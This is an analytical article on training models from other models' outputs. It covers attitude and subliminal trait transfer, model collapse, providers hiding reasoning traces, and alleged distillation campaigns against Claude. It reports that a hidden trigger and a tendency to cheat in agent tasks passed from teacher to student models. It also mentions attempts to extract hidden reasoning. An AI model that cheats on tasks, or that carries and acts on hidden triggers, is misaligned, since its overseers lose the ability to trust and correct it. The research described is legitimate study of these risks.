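All three models then answered questions in science and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly. They trained each student on the answers of one of these teachers, using students whose base models differed from the teachers'. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often each student avoided harm on ManagerBench.

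| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The teachers differed by 31.4 points, so even the Granite student, from another company's model family, took on about three quarters of the difference. Its accuracy on new science questions was almost the same with either teacher (64.1% and 64.2%), so an ordinary test would have missed the change. In one scenario, a delivery company can halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Both Granite students listed the same risks and benefits, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, while the other kept the safe ones.

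The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers built from Mistral Small, and the Granite students hardly differed. The students' refusal of harmful requests didn't consistently follow the teacher's attitude. The researchers deliberately gave their teachers opposite attitudes, so the differences between two ordinary models may be smaller.

The effect was difficult to remove. At about 2% of positions in the answers, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training cut the gap to 19.6 points for the Qwen student and 9.5 for Granite, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not reduce it. But finding the positions where the teachers differ requires a second version of the teacher with a different attitude, which a developer rarely has. Paraphrasing the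 answers with another model didn't remove the gap. Training on people's safety preferences afterwards raised the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student to 65.5%, but it also raised the original teacher's student to 72.5%.

### Subliminal learning and the shared base model

A teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seems to have no content, which researchers call subliminal learning. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a preference could pass through sequences of numbers, but largely only when the teacher and student shared a base model. The 2026 paper repeats the test with a million number sequences from a Qwen2.5-7B model instructed to love cats. After training on the numbers, a student built on the same model named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, depending on the training settings.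 A Llama student did so in only a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

Tests on other pairs of models have given conflicting results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found statistically significant transfer in every condition, including between two small Pythia models of different sizes, which can't have started from the same weights. The type of data may explain part of the difference. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which traits transferred between model families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers, and Tang and Yen's answers were in ordinary language.

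The traits can be more serious than a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that better letter counting, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat in agent tasks transferred, although the effect depended heavily on the setup.

These results complicate the advice to choose a teacher from the student's own family. If both come from the same base model, the student is more likely to pick up traits that nobody can see in the text.

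Changing the judge may also matter. Tang and Yen had students write their own answers, which one of the teachers only scored, token by token. The Granite student avoided harm in 33.4% of cases when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers and in 42.5% when the harm-avoiding teacher did. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim for ordinary reinforcement learning with a judge's scores.

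Examining the student's internal activations is unlikely to settle whether it has picked up a fault from the data. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion, and tried to find them with four tools that examine these activations. The tools generally did much worse when a model had learned its quirk from another model's answers than when the researchers had trained the quirk in directly. The better safeguard is to test the trial student's behaviour before and after training, including its decisions on matters the training data doesn't cover.

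### When generated data replaces the original

Model collapse is a gradual loss of quality and variety when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before. A simple calculation shows how it happens. Suppose a developer fits a bell curve to 100 real measurements, draws 100 new values from the curve, fits a new curve to those values and carries on. With the standard maximum-likelihood fit, sampling error shrinks the expected variance a little each time. After *T* generations of *n* values, the expected share of the original variance is:

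- if new values replace the old ones: (1 − 1/*n*)^*T*
- if new values join the old ones: (1 − 1/*n*) × (1 − 1/(4*n*)) × … × (1 − 1/(*T*²*n*))

| Generations | Replacing the data | Adding to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98% |

When new values replace the old ones, each generation keeps the previous errors and adds its own, and nothing corrects the curve. When the old values are kept, the real measurements stay in the pool, and each new batch makes up a smaller share of it. A language model loses rare words, uncommon facts and unusual styles in the same way that the curve loses variance.

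*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports the same contrast in experiments with language models, where accumulating data avoided the collapse that repeated replacement caused. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves, for a simple statistical model, that training on generated data alone always leads to collapse. It adds that developers who mix in real data must still choose the amount of generated data carefully. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a more optimistic argument, that even 1% real data changes the outcome.

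Training one student on one teacher's answers is only one step of this process, and a verifier adds information that the bell curve example lacks. The danger is greater when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, or when it is pretrained on web pages that other models wrote. In both cases a developer should keep the original data and add to it. This fits the results with rewritten web pages, which worked best when mixed with ordinary text.

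### Typical faults of each source

| Source | Typical faults | How they show in the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| People | Missing steps, mixed styles, answers secretly copied from a chatbot | Weak on problems that need a long search, and sometimes worse at related tasks |
| Programs | Many variations on few ideas, unnatural wording, errors in the verifier | High scores on similar puzzles and small gains elsewhere |
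| Open-weight models | Repeated phrasing, mistakes, the teacher's own attitudes | Uniform answers, or changed decisions on unrelated matters |
| The student itself | Correct answers by luck, few examples of hard problems | Progress stops after a few rounds, or the model becomes too confident |
| Closed frontier models | Hidden reasoning, the maker's style and attitudes | Confident answers without the knowledge behind them, or poor reasoning learned from summaries |

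The last row needs the same checks as the others. Tang and Yen used only open-weight teachers, so their figures don't show how much a student takes on from the newest closed models. But closed models do pass on some traits. Gudibande's student models copied ChatGPT's lists and authoritative tone. A closed teacher is also harder to investigate, because a developer can't retrain it to make a comparison version. If a substitute's student behaves differently from a frontier model's student, the developer should therefore compare both with the student model as it was before training on either source, then decide which source introduced the fault.

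## What data from the newest closed models still adds

Most of the closed models that substitutes have matched so far were old or cheap. The newest ones may be harder to replace, and some companies that make leading open-weight models seem to think so. Anthropic accuses five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages from its Claude models within five months of 2026. It is hard to measure how much such data helps, because closed providers hide part of it and the accused companies don't publish their training data. The available evidence suggests it helps most with long, difficult tasks and with student models already close to the frontier.

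### What customers can still see

Customers pay for a closed model's reasoning but usually can't read all of it. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, users normally see the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's exchanges with its tools. OpenAI hides the full trace because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training another model.

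OpenAI has also made the hidden traces harder to obtain. In its own automated tests, attempts to recover the reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hidden reasoning is also a loss for customers who don't want to train a model. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that visible reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Developers generating training data have a similar problem, since it is hard to find faults in a model's reasoning from a summary.

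### What the terms forbid

The providers' terms forbid only some kinds of training on outputs. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers, forbid using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI. They also forbid extracting outputs automatically, which leaves no practical way to generate a large dataset through a consumer account. OpenAI's *Business terms* also ban developing competing models, with some exceptions.

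According to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. The clause also forbids helping anyone else to do so. Anthropic's K12 terms, written for schools, use the same wording.

Google takes a similar position. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told U.S. senators in April 2026 that all three companies had detected Chinese firms training competing models on their outputs. All three considered this a breach of their terms. She added that academics commonly distill these companies' models, and that people largely accept this when the result won't compete commercially (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee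 on the Judiciary*).

Much therefore depends on what counts as competing. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its own letters hardly competes with OpenAI, while a company that sells a general chatbot clearly does. Publishing a dataset is a harder case, because the publisher may not compete with anyone but can't control who trains on the data. The restrictions matter most to developers of general-purpose models, who are also the most likely to want a frontier teacher.

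### Exact traces compared with visible output

OpenAI tested how much a student model gains from training on its models' hidden reasoning. Every training run started from the same pretrained student and used one teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. Some students learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and others from what users normally see. After supervised fine-tuning, the students went through a stage of reinforcement learning that O'Shei describes as lightweight.

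The fullest account of the results is in OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). An inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use to answer.

| Stage | Inference budget | Training data of the better student |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Not specified | Usually exact traces |
| After reinforcement learning | Largest tested | Exact traces |
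| After reinforcement learning | Smaller | Visible output |

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is slightly more favourable to exact traces, reporting that their advantage persisted at "higher inference budgets". Both accounts only rank the students, so they don't show how large the advantage was.

One plausible explanation is that exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if the student can finish within its output limit. Summaries teach a more compact style, which would help when that limit is tight. Reinforcement learning can also fill in much of what the summaries leave out, because the student practises its own reasoning. Similarly, in the AllSpark experiment, reinforcement learning almost eliminated a gap between two teachers' students on the main test.

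OpenAI has an interest in showing that hidden reasoning is worth protecting, and it concludes that protection can limit the transfer of hacking skills. The study is easier to believe because OpenAI also reported the reversal at smaller budgets, which weakens that argument.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test defences against distillation immediately after it, although developers may keep training the student. After reinforcement learning, data that is easy to obtain from closed services improved students' reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. OpenAI still found an advantage for exact traces at the largest budget, so the studies disagree about whether hiding the reasoning has any lasting effect on a student with plenty of computing power.

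Both results suggest that the poor performance of some closed teachers in the agent experiments may be partly temporary. Lù and Reddy's student, for example, got worse when Gemini did more hidden reasoning, but they tested it right after SFT. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning anyway should judge a closed teacher only after that stage.

However, all the students in OpenAI's study learned from the same closed teacher, so it lacks the comparison most useful to someone choosing between a closed and an open-weight teacher. Training another student on an open-weight model's complete traces would have shown whether full access to a somewhat weaker teacher makes up for its lower ability.

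### What the collected messages suggest

Without that experiment, companies' behaviour gives some evidence of what closed data is worth. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a chapter on what it calls illicit distillation. The table gives its figures for five companies, as reported in unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
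|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Anthropic also accuses MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no totals for them. Alibaba accounts for about four fifths of the exchanges in the table. These are accusations by a competitor, and China's foreign ministry has called similar charges by the US government groundless.

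The five companies accused of using Claude to generate training data all make open-weight models themselves, including Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM. They could have generated data with their own models, or with one another's, without breaking anyone's terms. If they used Claude instead, that suggests they expected it to add something the open-weight models couldn't. *Adversarial Distillation* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these firms to invest so much in a method that didn't work.

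An earlier case shows which skills they may have wanted. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes about 16 million exchanges with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, concentrated on agent work, tool use and programming. In some requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model would. Substitutes are weakest at long agent tasks, and grading can be just as demanding. The Center for a New American Security gives the example of converting a large program to another programming language, where the judge has to tell whether every connected feature still works.

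The companies also seem to have valued the newest models most. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to unwire.hk, Zhipu first targeted the cyber skills of Claude Fable, but settled for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections.

Recent outputs could be worth the trouble because they let a developer copy some of what another company's model gained from reinforcement learning without repeating the training. American developers now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to an article in the Hindustan Times.

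However, the number of messages is a poor measure of how much training data the companies gained. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic says they also trained on those answers, but part of the benefit would have been an immediate improvement in the product their customers were using.

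The amounts also varied greatly between companies. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates for DeepSeek-R1's SFT data. The Center for a New American Security makes the same comparison but concludes that each company's share would be larger by orders of magnitude. DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges, or 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens at Lambert's rate, which is less than its own SFT dataset. MiniMax, with 13 million exchanges, would have had far more.

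A company might collect outputs from closed models because they are cheap or because it fears that its rivals are doing the same, so its willingness to collect them doesn't show how much it gained.

### A company that says it won't distill

According to the Hindustan Times, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and he acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind.

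Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training there, explained the decision in a December speech reproduced in IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏* (2026). He said that adding a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training would quickly produce a large improvement, but would make it hard to tell whether the work on pretraining had been any good, so the team would learn less about building models. He also expects distillation to become less valuable, because future models may do more of their thinking in a form that people can't read.

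Zhu's first point is a strong endorsement of the data's short-term value from someone who has decided against using it. But it isn't a measurement, and a company that trails its competitors has reason to attribute the gap to its principles. Zhu himself gives other causes, including the American developers' head start, larger resources and greater skill at making synthetic data.

### How far Chinese models would trail without it

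Researchers usually express the difference between Chinese and American models as a lag in months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two kinds. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Most published figures are backward-looking.

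The newest closed models and their substitutes still differ a good deal in ability. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* puts the lag at six to eight months, and the Hindustan Times puts it at three to six. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, while DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier, scored 144.6, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap.

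Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that this last gap, between Chinese developers and the frontier, could almost double without distillation, the Hindustan Times reports. A gap of three to six months would become one of nearly six to twelve.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes a larger effect to distillation. It argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025 because distilling an American model and releasing the result takes that long. Without distillation, it says, the American lead might be "far larger than seven months". But a steady lag could have other causes, such as the time needed to copy published ideas or obtain enough chips.

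Toner is more cautious. She told the Senate that distillation clearly helps but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow so quickly. Stolen secrets may play a part, and real innovation does too. ByteDance, for example, says that Hyper-Connections, a design it proposed in 2024, let one type of model reach the same training results 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek later developed the idea further and used it in DeepSeek-V4. Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs for much of the progress, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*.

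Moonshot denied in July 2026 that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

A clean test of distillation's effect would require training a Chinese developer's model twice, with and without the distilled data. According to the Center for a New American Security, outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't help much either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming problems than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, since programming skill may be easier to copy, but developers could also have chosen to use limited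 computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

### Why a lag is a poor measure of lost teaching value

A developer who knew exactly how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones still couldn't predict how much worse a student would be with an open-weight teacher. The lag is measured by comparing what the two teachers can do, but a student benefits only from abilities that it lacks and can learn from the teacher's text.

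Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed teacher can solve 8,000 of 10,000 tasks, and the best open-weight teacher can solve 7,000 of those 8,000. Suppose also that a student learns mainly from tasks it can't yet solve, and that both teachers can solve every task the student can.

| Tasks the student already solves | New solutions from the closed teacher | New solutions from the open-weight teacher | Share lost by switching |
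|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 6,800 | 1,200 | 200 | 83% |

The teachers are the same in every row, but the loss ranges from a sixth to more than four fifths. This would explain why small students have often done well with open-weight teachers, while the companies that make those teachers apparently still wanted Claude's outputs. A company whose own model is among the best open-weight models has little to gain from training on the outputs of the others.

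The table assumes that a correct solution is equally useful whichever teacher wrote it. This is often wrong, as GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results as a teacher showed. An open-weight teacher also supplies complete traces and can score every token the student writes. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, argues that such dense supervision makes training much more efficient. These advantages may outweigh several months' difference in ability, but only on tasks the open-weight teacher can do at all.

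If the best open-weight model is seven months behind, it can do roughly what the best closed model could do seven months ago. A developer who would have been satisfied with that closed model as a teacher can now use the open-weight model instead. A developer who wants a student to match the newest closed models still has to wait for open-weight models to reach that level, and the closed models will have improved again by then.

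### Open-weight teachers that may depend on closed ones

Replacing a closed teacher with an open-weight one doesn't necessarily end the dependence on closed models. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, according to unwire.hk. If so, Lù and Reddy's student, a Qwen3.5 model, may have learned from Claude before they began. Any student trained on data from these Qwen models may also have learned from Claude indirectly. The Center for a New American Security says more generally that once one developer has built a closed model's skills into an open-weight model, others can freely distill those skills from it.

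Tracing this kind of inheritance is difficult. Researchers at the University of Tübingen and elsewhere compared the reasoning of several open-weight models with that of closed models on 90 questions, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. On some prompts, Kimi K3 produced text strikingly similar to the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, did not show this resemblance to Claude Opus. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Similar training problems or published examples could make two models reason alike, and a model could learn from another without copying its phrasing.

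Kimi K3 produced the agent runs in *Marathoner*. A developer can train on those runs without using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models or accepting their terms. But if K3 gained some of its ability by training on those models' outputs, and the two companies manage to stop Kimi's developer from getting more of them, the next Kimi may generate worse training data.

Developers can also get data through intermediaries. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data suppliers, according to unwire.hk. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from supporting this, but a provider has less control over people who never agreed to those terms.

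### One refusal and a joint refusal

Indirect dependence can make the loss from a refusal grow over time. The next table extends the invented example from the start, in which a student scored 60 with a frontier teacher and 57 with the best substitute. It assumes every teacher improves during the following year.

| Closed providers that refuse | Best available teacher | Student's score now | Student's score a year later |
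|---|---|---|---|
| None | A frontier model | 60 | 66 |
| One | A rival's frontier model | 60 | 66 |
| All, while makers of open-weight models still obtain closed data | An open-weight model | 57 | 63 |
| All, and nobody obtains closed data | An open-weight model | 57 | 61 |

As in the original example, a refusal by one provider has no effect, but a joint refusal causes an immediate loss of three points. If the joint refusal also stops the makers of open-weight models from learning from closed ones, the loss grows to five points within a year. A matched comparison between today's teachers would detect only the immediate three-point loss.

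In practice, the result would probably lie between the last two rows. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to the Hindustan Times, but it doesn't necessarily expect them to last. The measures may also cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. A provider that refuses alone takes that large loss while its rivals gain the customers. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) doubts that technical barriers alone will change the incentives for distillation.

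Losing access to data from closed models for a long time could eventually make other developers less dependent on it. The Center for a New American Security notes that China has a comparatively small industry for expert-written data and for the environments in which models practise tasks, and suggests that distillation may have been taking its place. Without data from closed models, Chinese developers would have more reason to pay for both. ByteDance has already chosen this approach, and some Chinese executives believe that a company that relies on American models will always come second.
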